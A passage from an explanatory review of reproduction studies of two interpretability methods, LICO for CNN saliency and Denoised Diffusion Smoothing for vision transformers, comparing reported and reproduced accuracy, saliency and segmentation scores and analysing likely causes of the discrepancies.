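|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lei and colleagues, ImageNet | 76.13 | 75.98 | 76.18 | 76.27 |
| Fletcher and colleagues, Imagenette | 87.3 ± 0.74 | 83.8 ± 1.58 | 88.0 ± 0.26 | 86.8 ± 1.58 |
| Fletcher and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 93.9 ± 0.13 | 93.6 ± 0.35 | 93.9 ± 0.11 | 93.6 ± 0.29 |
| Fletcher and colleagues, CIFAR-100 | 77.7 ± 0.08 | 78.0 ± 0.38 | 78.6 ± 0.33 | 77.0 ± 1.08 |
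| Fletcher and colleagues, 2,500 labels | 28.5 ± 0.39 | 23.6 ± 1.96 | 26.1 ± 1.10 | 18.6 ± 1.64 |
| Bartak and colleagues, ImageNet-S50 | 82.18 ± 1.32 | 81.87 ± 0.35 | 82.27 ± 0.49 | 81.60 ± 0.27 |

The re-implementations did reproduce one original finding from ImageNet, that the matching loss alone beats the transport loss alone. The matching loss did better in all four of Fletcher and colleagues' comparisons, and Bartak and colleagues' means have the same order. Several of these differences are within the spread, but the ordering is credible because it holds across datasets and implementations.

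The reproduction did not find the reported benefit of combining the losses. In all five of its rows, accuracy was lower with both losses than with the matching loss alone. With 2,500 labels, adding the transport loss to the matching loss lowered accuracy by a further 7.5 points. On CIFAR-100, the matching loss alone gave 78.6%, 0.9 points above the baseline in this table. That is the best sign of a real accuracy gain in either study, but the gain over the main experiment's 78.1% baseline is only 0.5 points, well within the noise.

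In the original ablation, Grad-CAM saliency maps had Overall scores of 40.2 for the baseline, 40.6 with the transport loss, 41.4 with the matching loss and 42.0 with both. All three versions with added losses gained more than three points on Insertion and lost about two on Deletion. On ImageNet-S50, all three scored below the baseline's 48.4, with 47.7 for the matching loss, 44.7 for the transport loss and 44.3 for both. Fletcher and colleagues found no clear pattern across their three saliency methods. With Grad-CAM, the combination scored higher than either loss alone on all three of their datasets, though only by 49.0 to 48.9 on Imagenette, and the baseline scored higher still on two of the three.

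Fletcher and colleagues also varied the loss weights on CIFAR-100, training one network with the same seed for each of 25 combinations. Part of the grid reads as follows, in percent:

| Weight of the matching loss ($\alpha$) | $\beta = 0$ | $\beta = 1$ | $\beta = 5$ | $\beta = 10$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 77.9 | 77.6 | 75.4 | 77.6 |
| 1 | 78.7 | 78.2 | 76.0 | 77.0 |
| 10 | 78.7 | 77.0 | 76.8 | 74.4 |

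The published setting, $\alpha = 10$ and $\beta = 1$, gave 77.0% accuracy, and training for 300 or 500 epochs instead of 200 did not improve it. The best result, 78.7%, came with the transport loss switched off. Each setting was run once, so differences of half a point mean little, but accuracy tended to fall as the weight of the transport loss grew.

Bartak and colleagues changed the prompts instead. In the original design, all classes share the same context tokens, which come before the class name. CLIP's text encoder processes tokens from left to right, so these tokens have the same features for every class, and only the last token carries information about the class. Giving each class its own context tokens raised the share of saliency inside the object from 0.396 to 0.418, and moving the class name to the front raised it to 0.419. Top-1 accuracy was 81.9% with the first change and 80.5%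 with the second, compared with 81.6% for LICO as published. These are single runs, and both variants still put less saliency on the object than the baseline, which scored 0.459.

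## Why the LICO gains did not reappear

Neither team established why its results differed from the original results. Their papers suggest several possible causes, and a close reading of the original paper adds a few more. The teams tested some of these in experiments and saw others in the released code, but they could only suspect the rest.

### The released code

Lei and colleagues say in their abstract that the source code is available, but according to Bartak and colleagues, the repository held no code until 12 January 2024, about three months after the preprint. Fletcher and colleagues got the code only after emailing to point out that it was missing. The code had a routine for the transport loss but no training loop and at most part of the matching loss, so nobody could rerun the original experiments.

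The parts that did exist differed from the paper. In this table, a dash means that neither team describes the point.

| | Paper | Released code | Fletcher and colleagues | Bartak and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shares in the matching loss | from negated distances | from plain distances | as in the paper | as in the paper |
| Text side of the transport loss | 13 tokens | one vector per class | published routine, then a rewrite from the paper | as in the paper |
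| Context tokens | shared by all classes | separate for each class | as in the paper | as in the paper, plus one run with separate tokens |
| Temperature | learned, without limits | – | learned, plus a test with it fixed at 1 | learned, between 0.01 and 1 |
| Shuffling of the tokens | at every step | – | not mentioned | not mentioned |

The first row concerns a missing minus sign. In the paper, shares come from $\exp(-D/\tau)$, so an item's nearest neighbours get the largest shares, but Bartak and colleagues found that the code leaves out the minus. In the earlier example of a wolf, a husky and a lorry, this changes the wolf's row of text shares from 0.71, 0.26 and 0.04 to 0.04, 0.11 and 0.84. The loss still reaches zero when the image distances equal the text distances, so the code would still align the two. But it would mostly enforce the distance between wolf and lorry and give little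 weight to the closeness of wolf and husky, which is the kind of information the text features were supposed to add.

Nobody measured the effect of this discrepancy. Both teams implemented the formula as printed. If the original results came from code without the minus sign, neither study tested the method that produced them.

### Transport to a single point

Fletcher and colleagues found that the released code reduces each prompt to one vector, taken from the end-of-text token. This is the usual way to get a sentence embedding from CLIP. As *TuneVLSeg* (2024) explains, the text encoder outputs a vector for every token, and the last one represents the whole sentence. A single vector works well for comparing a caption with a picture, but it leaves the transport loss nothing to optimise.

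Each row of the transport plan $T$ must add up to $1/N$ and each column to $1/M$. With $M = 1$ there is only one column, so each row consists of a single entry, and that entry has to be the row's total:

$$T_{n1} = \frac{1}{N} \quad \text{for every } n$$

The column then adds up to 1, as it should. Only one plan satisfies the constraints, and the minimum over all plans is just the cost of that one:

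$$D_{OT} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} C_{n1}$$

The Sinkhorn algorithm returns this plan after one round, whatever the value of $\lambda$. If all vectors have unit length and the cost is one minus their cosine similarity, the loss equals $1 - \bar{f}\cdot g$, where $\bar{f}$ is the average of the feature maps and $g$ is the text vector. Training therefore pulls the average map towards the text vector and gives every map the same weight.

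In the earlier example with a fur map and a snow map, the best plan matched fur to "wolf" and snow to a context token. With a single vector for "wolf", both maps have to be matched to it. If the transport cost is 0.1 for fur and 0.8 for snow, the loss is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.45, and training reduces it partly by making the snow map more like "wolf". Lei and colleagues introduced optimal transport to keep redundant maps apart from the relevant ones, but this version pushes them together. Fletcher and colleagues say that using a single vector makes the transport loss meaningless. The loss still changes the network, but it no longer determines which map is matched to which token.

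The original paper effectively tests this case in its experiment on the number of context tokens, where the setting with no context tokens leaves only the class name. ImageNet accuracy in that setting was 75.64%, the lowest of the six settings and 0.49 points below the baseline. If the original experiments otherwise used all 13 tokens, this result suggests that transport to a single point hurts accuracy. If they used the released code's single vector throughout, the paper is wrong to attribute the gain with 12 context tokens to matching feature maps with individual tokens. The number of context tokens could still matter in that case, because the final vector depends on all the tokens before it.

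The shortcut cannot fully explain why the reproductions failed. Fletcher and colleagues first tried the published transport routine and then wrote their own version exactly as the paper describes it, and neither recovered the gains. They do not report separate scores for the two versions.

### Context tokens that ignore the class

CLIP's text encoder has a causal mask, described in *Uncovering the Text Embedding in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024), that stops the 12 context tokens from drawing on the class name that follows, so their features are the same for every class. This affects the transport loss most, because every token receives the same total weight and 12/13 of it (92%) goes to vectors that carry no information about the class. The class token gets the equivalent of about 158 of ResNet-50's 2,048 feature maps. The matching loss is affected much less, because it depends on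 distances between prompts, and rows that are identical in two prompts cancel out. This may be why the matching loss did better than the transport loss in all three papers, but nobody has tested that explanation directly.

Bartak and colleagues tried two fixes, giving each class its own context tokens and putting the class name first. Each recovered a little over a third of the saliency that LICO had moved off the object, and each spread saliency more evenly over several objects of the same class. The score for evenness, where lower is better, improved from 0.253 to 0.219 with separate context tokens, almost back to the baseline, and to 0.206 with the class name first, slightly better than the baseline. Accuracy stayed below the baseline, so these single runs suggest that the position of the class name explains part of the problem with the saliency maps but not the missing gain in accuracy.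 According to Fletcher and colleagues, the released code also gives each class its own context tokens, so the first fix is closer to the code than to the paper.

There may be a deeper problem with the transport loss. For ResNet-50, a flattened feature map consists of 49 numbers, one for each cell of a 7 × 7 grid, and the small text network also turns each token into 49 numbers. A token can therefore resemble a feature map only by having high values in the same cells. But the token's numbers depend only on the class, not on the picture, so the loss rewards the network for activating the same cells in every picture of a wolf, whether the wolf stands on the left or on the right. This could push saliency off the object and might contribute to the highlighted edges in Bartak and colleagues' maps, but it is only a suspicion, since no experiment has isolated the effect.

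### The learned temperature

Both teams worried that training could satisfy the matching loss without changing any features, simply by raising the learned temperature $\tau$. As $\tau$ grows, every $\exp(-D/\tau)$ approaches 1, and with $B$ pictures in the batch every share approaches $1/B$. The image shares and text shares become equal, so the KL divergence between them goes to zero. For large $\tau$, a row's divergence is approximately

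$$\text{KL}_i \approx \frac{1}{2\tau^2}\,\text{Var}_s\big(D(F_i,F_s) - D(G_i,G_s)\big)$$

where the variance runs over the items $s$ in the batch. Raising the temperature tenfold therefore cuts the loss about a hundredfold. In the example with the wolf, the divergence is 0.11 at $\tau = 1$, 0.003 at $\tau = 10$ and 0.00003 at $\tau = 100$, although the features stay exactly where they were.

This weakens one piece of the original evidence. Lei and colleagues plot a KL divergence on CIFAR-10 that falls steadily under LICO, and conclude that the image features approach the prompts. A rising temperature would produce a similar curve, unless they held it constant for the plot. But the incentive to raise $\tau$ shrinks with the cube of $\tau$, so training may never raise it much. None of the three papers reports the temperature at the end of training.

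Fletcher and colleagues tested the idea on CIFAR-10 by fixing $\tau$ at 1. The saliency columns give Overall scores.

| | Accuracy (%) | Grad-CAM | Grad-CAM++ | RISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 93.6 ± 0.09 | 25.8 | 11.8 | 35.7 |
| LICO, learned temperature | 93.5 ± 0.08 | 30.1 | 2.2 | 34.0 |
| LICO, fixed temperature | 93.4 ± 0.08 | 28.7 | 0.0 | 31.4 |

Fixing the temperature made almost no difference to accuracy and did not improve any of the saliency scores. The team concludes that the choice is unlikely to matter. The test covers only one dataset, where the original gain was just 0.2 points. But Bartak and colleagues independently support the conclusion. They limited the temperature in all their LICO models, as CLIP does, so training could not lower the matching loss by making the temperature very high. The gains still did not appear on ImageNet-S50. The limit also rules out negative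 temperatures, which would have the same effect as the missing minus sign. The unbounded temperature is a flaw in the published formula, but it probably did not cause the failures.

### Steps that the re-implementations may lack

The most plausible untested explanation is that the reproductions left out token shuffling. Neither reproduction paper mentions it, though both describe their implementations as close to the original. In Lei and colleagues' experiments, shuffling contributed most of the gain on CIFAR-100, 1.2 of the 1.8 points gained on car models, and 0.6 of the 0.7 points on flowers. On CIFAR-10, accuracy without shuffling was 95.45%, slightly below the baseline's 95.6%.

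If the teams left out shuffling, their accuracy results hardly conflict with the original ones. The 0.4-point gain that remained on CIFAR-100 without it is well within the confidence interval from Fletcher and colleagues' main experiment. Their small loss on CIFAR-10 would also be roughly as expected from the original figures. But leaving out shuffling would not explain everything. Shuffling added only 0.05 points on ImageNet and 0.2 points of the 2.6-point gain on bird species, and Lei and colleagues give no saliency scores without it.

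The paper is also unclear about which tokens are shuffled. The text mentions only the context tokens, but the algorithm also lists the class name. If the class name moves to a random position, on average half the context tokens come after it and receive information about the class, which would make the causal mask less of a problem. The closest test is Bartak and colleagues' run with the class name always first, which had lower accuracy than standard LICO.

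The two studies may also have scaled their feature vectors differently. The LICO paper mentions normalised features for the transport loss but does not explain how it scales features for the matching loss. Bartak and colleagues rescaled all features to unit length, and suspect that the original experiments used some normalisation or regularisation that the paper omits. For two unit vectors $f$ and $g$, the squared Euclidean distance is $2 - 2\cos(f,g)$, so their matching loss should behave much like one based on cosine similarity. With cosine similarity, Lei and colleagues got 81.85% on CIFAR-100, 0.37 points less than with Euclidean distance but 0.95 above the baseline. Rescaling could therefore explain part of the missing gain on CIFAR-100, but probably not all of it.

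In the original results, small changes to the method seem to be enough to remove the gain. Lei and colleagues report ImageNet accuracy for ten other variants of LICO, and five fall below the baseline: those with no, four or eight context tokens, the one with the transport loss alone, and the one with random prompts that stay fixed during training. Random prompts also lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 0.7 points. Chance may explain the smaller differences, but a re-implementation whose prompts learned badly could easily fall below the baseline, as both teams' versions did.

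### Gains smaller than the sampling error

The 0.14-point gain on ImageNet needs no special explanation for failing to reappear. A test on 50,000 pictures estimates a network's accuracy with a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.7613 \times 0.2387}{50{,}000}} \approx 0.0019$$

or 0.19 points, more than the whole gain. This overstates the uncertainty somewhat, because both networks saw the same pictures, and pictures that both get right or both get wrong do not affect the difference. Suppose that exactly one of the networks is right on 10% of the pictures, which makes 5,000. If chance decides which one, the difference between them has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{5{,}000}$, or about 71 pictures. LICO was ahead by 70.

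This sampling error partly overlaps with the variation between seeds. In *ResNet strikes back*, the spread across seeds was 0.1 points on the usual 50,000 validation pictures and 0.23 on a newer set of 10,000. Sampling error alone would grow by a factor of $\sqrt{5}$, or 2.2, on a set one fifth the size. Much of the variation between seeds therefore seems to come from the limited number of test pictures, and adding the two together would count some of the noise twice.

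The gain on CIFAR-100, however, probably did not come from chance. It is 1.3 points, or 130 of the 10,000 test pictures. That is 2.4 times the standard error of the difference, which is 0.55 points even if the two test results are treated as independent. The reported spreads are also small enough to make lucky seeds an unlikely explanation. LICO's spread is remarkably small at 0.02 points, or two pictures, whereas Fletcher and colleagues' LICO runs on the same dataset varied by 0.90 points. The gain may have come from the method, a step missing from the paper, or better tuning for LICO than for the baseline.

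### Errors in the tables

The original paper has other slips besides swapping the RISE and Score-CAM scores and calling the gains consistent despite one loss. It describes the Deletion test as replacing pixels of a blurred image with pixels of the original, which is the Insertion test. Anyone rebuilding the Deletion test from the paper would therefore have to guess how Lei and colleagues removed pixels. The paper also defines the entropy term in the transport loss with the wrong sign, though the solution printed after it is the standard one.

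The reproduction papers also contain small errors. In Fletcher and colleagues' ablation, the Grad-CAM++ Overall score for the matching loss alone on CIFAR-10 is listed as 2.6, but the Insertion and Deletion scores beside it work out to 5.1. LICO's Grad-CAM++ Insertion score on CIFAR-100 is 33.8 in one table and 32.8 in another. The network for the ImageNet subset is ResNet-18 in the text but ResNet-50 in a table caption. Bartak and colleagues write in their discussion that both changes to the prompts improved accuracy, but their table shows that accuracy fell when the class name came first.

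None of these errors reverses a finding. Nor does the misprinted Grad-CAM baseline on CIFAR-100, although correcting it more than halves LICO's deficit there.

### Comparing two models by Insertion and Deletion

Petsiuk and colleagues designed Insertion and Deletion to compare saliency methods on a given network. If the network stays the same, a difference in score can only come from the order in which the maps rank the pixels. LICO changes the network, so a difference in score may come from the maps, from how the new network reacts to partly covered pictures, or from both.

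To show the problem, Bartak and colleagues put a small red dot in the top left corner of every picture of one class in ImageNet-S50. They then trained a ResNet-18 from scratch, without random crops or flips, so that the dot stayed in place. The network learned to rely on the dot, and the saliency maps for that class highlighted it. The Deletion score, where lower is better, was 0.026 for the marked class and 0.129 for the whole dataset.

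This is because the network loses its evidence once the test covers the dot. Lei and colleagues covered 3.6% of the pixels at each step. If the first step reduces the probability of the class from 1 to 0, the area under the curve is ½ × 0.036 = 0.018. A network that recognised the animal by its head, fur and legs would lose confidence more slowly and score worse, even with a perfect map.

The low score is correct for the map, which faithfully shows that the network relies on the dot, but it doesn't mean that the network is better or easier to trust. The experiment is also small, covering one marked class, reporting Deletion but not Insertion, and comparing classes within one network. Bartak and colleagues describe its overall score of 0.129 as comparable to those of their ordinary models, but their ordinary baseline scored 0.243. The marked class is only one of 50 and can't account for that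 gap, so training without crops and flips may have nearly halved the score by itself.

*Normalized AOPC* (Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues, 2024) uses exact arithmetic to demonstrate the same effect for text models. It compares two simple models that each add up four inputs, so the true importance of each input is its weight. The weights are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 in the first model and 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 and 0 in the second. The paper uses related measures, but Insertion and Deletion give the same result. With perfect explanations for both, the first model has a Deletion score of 0.375 and an Insertion score of 0.625, and the second has 0.225 and 0.775. The Overall scores are therefore 0.25 and 0.55. This difference of 0.30 arises entirely because the second model depends mostly on one input. The largest improvement that Lei and colleagues reported was 0.043 on the same scale.

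Real networks differ in this way too. On one dataset, Edin and colleagues found that the best score any explanation could reach averaged about 0.3 for one language model and 0.8 for another. They counted eleven studies at leading conferences that had compared models by such scores. They propose finding the best and worst possible scores for each model and input, then reporting where the actual score falls between them. In their experiments, this sometimes changed which model appeared to have the more faithful explanations.

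This correction would be feasible for LICO. A Grad-CAM map on ResNet-50 has 49 cells, far too many to try every order, but the approximate search that Edin and colleagues propose would need several thousand passes through the network per picture, about as many as RISE. Neither Lei and colleagues nor the reproduction teams made this correction, so readers cannot tell from any of their Insertion and Deletion results whether a difference in score comes from a better map or from a different network.

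How a network is trained can also affect how reliable the scores are. Gomez and Mouchère (2023), in *Enhancing Post-Hoc Explanation Benchmark Reliability for Image Classification*, note that partly masked pictures look unlike anything in the training data, so a network may respond to them erratically. They trained ResNet-50 in eight ways, some of which used masked pictures, pictures with small adversarial changes, or a loss that discourages overconfidence. They checked how consistently the scores ranked twelve saliency methods from one picture to the next. Some of the changes made the rankings significantly more consistent, depending on the score and the dataset. LICO also changes the training loss, and might change how a network responds to masked pictures without making its maps more or less faithful.

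If Insertion and Deletion cannot compare two networks, neither the original scores nor the lower scores in the reproductions show how LICO affected the faithfulness of its explanations. The reproductions are still evidence that the reported scores do not recur. Training details unrelated to the quality of the maps can move the scores by several points, which may help explain why.

### The case for the original results

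Both teams lacked the computing power to repeat many of the original experiments. Bartak and colleagues note that the low resolution of CIFAR-100 may leave LICO few visual details to connect with words. Neither team tested a vision transformer, a network that processes a picture as a sequence of patches. Lei and colleagues reported that LICO improved such a network on ImageNet, raising accuracy from 77.9% to 78.2% and Insertion from 55.2 to 56.0, and lowering Deletion from 14.4 to 13.8. They also reported that the most salient point fell on the object more often with all six saliency methods they tried. The gain was negligible for Grad-CAM but reached 1.5 points for Score-CAM and 1.6 for XRAI, with spreads of about 0.2.

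The reproductions also started from weaker baselines. Without LICO, Fletcher and colleagues' Wide ResNet was 2.8 points less accurate on CIFAR-100 than the original. They had set aside 2,500 of the 50,000 training images for validation, which may explain a little of the gap. The original paper does not give the depth and width of its Wide ResNets, so they took these from papers it cites. A weak baseline should not by itself hide a gain, because it usually leaves more room for improvement. But it suggests that the original training included something the re-implementation lacked, and LICO may depend on it.

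Fletcher and colleagues looked for such a setting on CIFAR-100. They varied the loss weights, the number of epochs, and the weight decay, which controls how strongly training shrinks the model's weights. Of the five weight decay values they tried, from 0.01 to 0.000001, the published value of 0.0001 gave the best accuracy, 77.0%. They report no search over the learning rate or the random changes made to training images, so these could still be causes, though there is no direct evidence that they are.

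The two failures are also fairly independent. The teams used different networks and wrote separate training code. Bartak and colleagues took the Insertion and Deletion tests from the published code for CGC, while Fletcher and colleagues wrote their own. A simple programming error would have had to occur twice to explain both results, but a gap in the LICO paper's description, such as the doubtful role of shuffling, would affect both teams.

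Lei and colleagues could have settled several of these questions. Fletcher and colleagues emailed them for more than four weeks and received only the incomplete code, with no written reply. Bartak and colleagues tried email and GitHub, and asked specifically about normalisation, but had received no answer by the end of their study. The preprint record lists only one version, dated 15 October 2023, so it contains no correction or added detail. No public reply to either reproduction has been found, nor has a later study that uses LICO successfully. This silence is weak evidence about the method, since researchers leave emails unanswered for many reasons.

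A small experiment with shuffling switched on could test the most promising explanation. If accuracy on CIFAR-100 varies between seeds as much as it did for Fletcher and colleagues, detecting a gain of 1.3 points would take about six runs with LICO and six without. Each of their runs took around four hours, so all twelve would take about two days on one graphics processor.

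## Faithful Vision Transformers: the trend held, the numbers and theorems did not

*Improving Interpretation Faithfulness for Vision Transformers* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proposed Denoised Diffusion Smoothing (DDS), which cleans each picture before it reaches a trained classifier. Unlike LICO, DDS leaves the network's weights unchanged. Hu and colleagues reported better saliency maps and higher accuracy on pictures that an attacker had altered, along with proofs that the explanations stay stable. Two teams later reproduced the improvement, but one of them measured very different scores and could not verify either of the two theorems it checked.

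### How DDS works

A vision transformer cuts a picture of 224 × 224 pixels into 196 square patches. In each layer, self-attention computes weights that determine how much information each patch receives from the others. These attention weights are an obvious starting point for a saliency map, but an adversarial attack, which changes the pixels too slightly for a person to notice, can shift them to the wrong part of the picture.

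DDS handles a picture in four steps:

1. Add random Gaussian noise to every pixel. The default standard deviation $\sigma$ is 8/255, or eight of the 255 brightness levels.
2. Remove the noise with a diffusion model, an image generator that has learned to turn noise into pictures by removing a little at a time.
3. Pass the cleaned picture to the unchanged transformer, and compute the prediction and the saliency map as usual.
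4. Repeat with fresh noise, then average the maps and count how often each class wins.

The noise masks the attacker's precise pattern, and the diffusion model restores a natural-looking picture without it. These steps don't retrain the transformer. Hu and colleagues did fine-tune transformers and train diffusion models for some datasets, but that was preparation rather than part of DDS.

The paper leaves some of these steps unclear. The algorithm averages the maps, but the implementation notes describe dropping the least important tenth of each map and then taking the highest value at each pixel. The number of denoising steps is also puzzling. DDS is supposed to start the diffusion model at the step $t$ whose usual noise level matches the added noise:

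$$\frac{1-a_t}{a_t} = \sigma^2$$

Here $a_t$ describes how much of the original picture remains at step $t$. With the published noise schedule and pixel values from −1 to 1, noise of 8/255 corresponds to about step 16. Hu and colleagues list step 45, which corresponds to noise of about 20/255. A diffusion model that starts there treats the picture as noisier than it is and probably smooths away more detail.

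### The definition of a faithful transformer

Hu and colleagues call a transformer faithful if small changes to the picture leave both its attention and its predictions nearly the same. Let $f(x)$ be the attention vector for picture $x$, with one number per patch, and let $T_k$ be the set of the $k$ patches with the highest numbers. For every picture $x$ and every altered picture $x'$ within distance $R$ of it, two conditions must hold:

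$$\frac{|T_k(f(x)) \cap T_k(f(x'))|}{k} \ge \beta \qquad \text{and} \qquad D\big(\bar{y}(x), \bar{y}(x')\big) \le \gamma$$

The condition on attention requires at least a share $\beta$ of the top $k$ patches to stay in the top $k$. The condition on predictions limits the divergence $D$ between the two sets of class probabilities $\bar{y}$. Hu and colleagues use the Rényi divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and has an adjustable order $\alpha$ above 1.

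Suppose $k$ is 4 and $\beta$ is 0.75. If the top four patches of the wolf picture show two areas of snow, the head and a tree, an attack may replace the tree with the body but may not replace two patches. The condition on predictions is still necessary, because attention values can change while their ranking stays the same. Hu and colleagues give the vectors (0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 0.7) and (0.2, 0.8, 0.9, 2), which rank the patches identically but could lead to different predictions.

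### The segmentation test

Kurek and colleagues, one of the two reproduction teams, repeated the main experiment on 4,276 ImageNet pictures in which people had outlined the objects. They attacked each picture with projected gradient descent, which changes the pixels in ten small steps to maximize the classifier's error, moving no pixel by more than 8/255. They then computed a saliency map, counted every pixel above the map's average as object and the rest as background, and compared the result with the human outline. The score, mean intersection over union (mIoU), averages the overlap for the object and the background, with 1 being a perfect match.

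The experiment covers six saliency methods. Raw Attention uses the attention weights of a single layer, and Rollout combines them across layers. LRP (layer-wise relevance propagation) passes the class score backwards through the network and divides it among the inputs. Transformer Attribution, the method Hu and colleagues combined with DDS, uses both relevance and gradients. Kurek and colleagues also tested Grad-CAM and the newer Attribution Rollout. They used two pre-trained transformers, the original ViT and a variant, DeiT. Arrows show the effect of adding DDS.

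| mIoU | Hu and colleagues, ViT, attacked | Kurek and colleagues, ViT, no attack | Kurek and colleagues, ViT, attacked | Kurek and colleagues, DeiT, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw Attention | 0.54 | 0.46 | 0.43 → 0.46 | 0.44 → 0.38 |
| Rollout | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.52 → 0.58 | 0.48 → 0.47 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.58 | 0.41 | 0.42 → 0.47 | 0.39 → 0.47 |
| LRP | 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.40 → 0.41 | 0.37 → 0.36 |
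| Transformer Attribution | 0.62 → 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.52 → 0.58 | 0.46 → 0.60 |
| Attribution Rollout | – | – | 0.53 → 0.60 | 0.45 → 0.61 |

The central claim held. With Transformer Attribution on ViT, the attack lowered the score from 0.62 to 0.52, and DDS raised it by 0.06, recovering a little over half of the loss. That is twice the reported gain of 0.03. The experiment used one random seed, but a difference of 0.06 over 4,276 pictures is too large to be chance, though differences of 0.01 are less certain.

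DDS lowered some scores on DeiT. Raw Attention fell from 0.44 to 0.38, and its pixel accuracy fell from 0.66 to 0.60. Rollout and LRP each lost 0.01. Hu and colleagues had presented DDS as a plug-in that works with any method for making attention maps, and these results support that claim for most combinations.

It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from resisting the attack. Grad-CAM on ViT scored 0.41 without an attack and 0.42 with one, so the attack did not lower its score, yet DDS raised it to 0.47. Combining several maps or smoothing the picture may make a map fit an object's outline better, even without an attack. Scores for DDS on unattacked pictures would separate the two effects, but Kurek and colleagues report none for this test. They also don't specify whether they computed the attack against the transformer alone or against the transformer and denoiser together, which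 would make it harder to resist.

A second experiment masks between 10% and 90% of the pixels and measures the classifier's accuracy. Masking the most relevant pixels first resembles the Deletion test, with accuracy in place of probability. When the least relevant pixels are masked first, accuracy should stay high. Kurek and colleagues ran this experiment on 4,000 of the 50,000 validation images and found the same ranking of methods as the original, though stronger attacks made less difference than Hu and colleagues had reported.

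### Disagreements between text and tables

Kurek and colleagues' text does not always match their results. In their overview of the segmentation test, they state that DDS improved only LRP among the baseline methods. In their table, however, LRP was one of the methods that gained least, rising 0.01 on ViT and falling 0.01 on DeiT, while Rollout and Grad-CAM gained 0.05 or more on ViT. They later describe results as similar or better for all methods and models, although Raw Attention dropped on DeiT. They also suggest that DDS helps less when a saliency method does not use gradients, but Rollout uses none and gained as much on ViT as Transformer Attribution did.

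DDS increased runtime by a factor of 10.2 to 13.9 in all twelve pairs of runs, typically from just under an hour to about ten hours. The text also understates this increase, reporting that runtime and emissions rose more than tenfold "in some cases". That phrase is accurate for the estimated carbon emissions, which rose by a factor of 4.8 to 21.5.

Hu and colleagues called DDS efficient, reporting that it took 0.32 seconds to denoise each copy of a picture. Kurek and colleagues used two copies per picture, and their runtimes work out to about 3.9 seconds per copy. The two teams may have run the diffusion model a different number of times. In the original timings, denoising took 0.318 seconds from step 8 and 0.333 seconds from step 193, which suggests that the model ran only once in each case. If Kurek and colleagues ran it for all 45 steps, that would explain much of the difference. Even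 at 0.32 seconds per copy, the 100,000 repetitions that Hu and colleagues mention as an example would take almost nine hours for one picture.

### The original numbers

The largest mismatch in the segmentation test is in the baselines. Hu and colleagues reported 0.58 for Grad-CAM under attack, while Kurek and colleagues measured 0.42. Chefer and colleagues' 2021 paper introducing Transformer Attribution gives 0.41 without any attack. If the original 0.58 were right, an attack designed to harm the classifier would have greatly improved its saliency map.

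Kurek and colleagues have good evidence that their measurements are sound. Without an attack, they obtained 61.99% for Transformer Attribution, close to the 61.95% that Chefer and colleagues had published, and 46.37% for Raw Attention, the same as the published score. The Rollout and LRP scores at first differed from the published ones because the code from Hu and colleagues handles one part of the calculation differently. The scores matched closely once Kurek's team switched to Chefer and colleagues' version.

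The original scores also follow an unusually regular pattern. The main table in Hu and colleagues' paper has 144 scores, covering three transformers, six methods and eight measures. Kurek and colleagues noticed that 142 of them can be derived from eight numbers. For every measure, DeiT scores exactly 0.01 higher than ViT, and Swin scores 0.02 higher. Transformer Attribution is always 0.03 below its version with DDS, and the other methods follow at fixed intervals of 0.02, or 0.01 for classification accuracy. Separate measurements on different networks and datasets would normally vary more. Kurek and colleagues draw no conclusion about the cause, and nobody has published an explanation.

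The pattern does not hold in the original results for slightly stronger attacks. When the limit per pixel rises from 8/255 to 9/255, the mIoU for Transformer Attribution on ViT drops from 0.62 to 0.43. DDS lowers the mIoU in three of the six comparisons in these additional ImageNet results. On Swin at 9/255, for example, DDS lowers it from 0.56 to 0.49. The accompanying text nevertheless states that DDS consistently outperforms all other methods.

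The reported accuracy under attack is inconsistent too. For an unprotected ViT on ImageNet pictures and an attack of 8/255, the main table lists an accuracy of 82%, which DDS raises to 85%. Another table, for what looks like the same condition, lists 0% without DDS and 83% with it. All percentages in that table are multiples of 1/47, which suggests a sample of only 47 pictures. Denoising accounts for nearly all of the improvement there. The classifier gets 38 of the 47 pictures right with the diffusion model alone, 39 with full DDS, and none with random noise but no denoising.

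On unattacked images, accuracy depends on the amount of noise. Hu and colleagues measured 85.2% for ViT without DDS, 86.4% with noise of 2/255, 84.8% with 5/255 and 79.6% with 10/255. The default of 8/255 therefore probably lowers accuracy on these images.

### Outdated code and the second reproduction

Kurek and colleagues could not check the original code, because the paper listed no official repository. They worked from a notebook published by one of the original authors, which produced example pictures but contained none of the main experiments. When they reran it, they got nearly identical heat maps. The notebook differed from the paper in places, for instance by varying the noise level from one cell to the next. It was also the team's only source for the number of noisy copies per picture, which was ten for illustrations made before an attack and two for everything else.

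At the end of January, the team emailed Hu and colleagues, who replied that the public code was outdated and that they would soon release the version used for the paper. They had not released it when the reproduction appeared. In April, Kurek and colleagues asked for the code again and proposed a meeting, but received no answer. Missing code also kept the reproduction teams from tracing the differences in the LICO case.

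Kurek and colleagues suspect the scores are higher because the newer code improved all the methods. That is possible, but Grad-CAM and the other baselines are established methods with public implementations, so it's not obvious what improvement could add 0.16 to one of their scores. Fine-tuning is another possible cause. According to the original implementation notes, Hu and colleagues fine-tuned their transformers for up to 50 epochs on downstream datasets, whereas Kurek and colleagues used the pre-trained weights unchanged. If the fine-tuning extended to the networks in the ImageNet segmentation test, it could have changed both the maps and the effect of the attack, but nobody has tested this explanation or the one about newer code.

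In *Reproducibility Study of "Improving Interpretation Faithfulness for Vision Transformers"*, a second team, Changlani, Hucko and colleagues (2025), reached a similar verdict on the overall trend. They met "certain challenges" in reproducing the original study but found that its main claims still hold. *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* published both reproductions and gave this one a reproducibility certification.

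Kurek and colleagues extended the work by varying the saliency method while keeping one diffusion model. Changlani and colleagues tried other diffusion models and examined how far the added robustness generalises. Together, their results make it unlikely that the benefit comes from a quirk of one program, but agreement on the direction of the effect does not support the original numbers.

### The two theorems

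The proofs rest on the way noise blurs the difference between two pictures. Suppose an attacker moves a picture by a distance of at most $R$. After DDS adds noise, the Rényi divergence between the noisy versions of the original and the altered picture is at most

$$\frac{\alpha R^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

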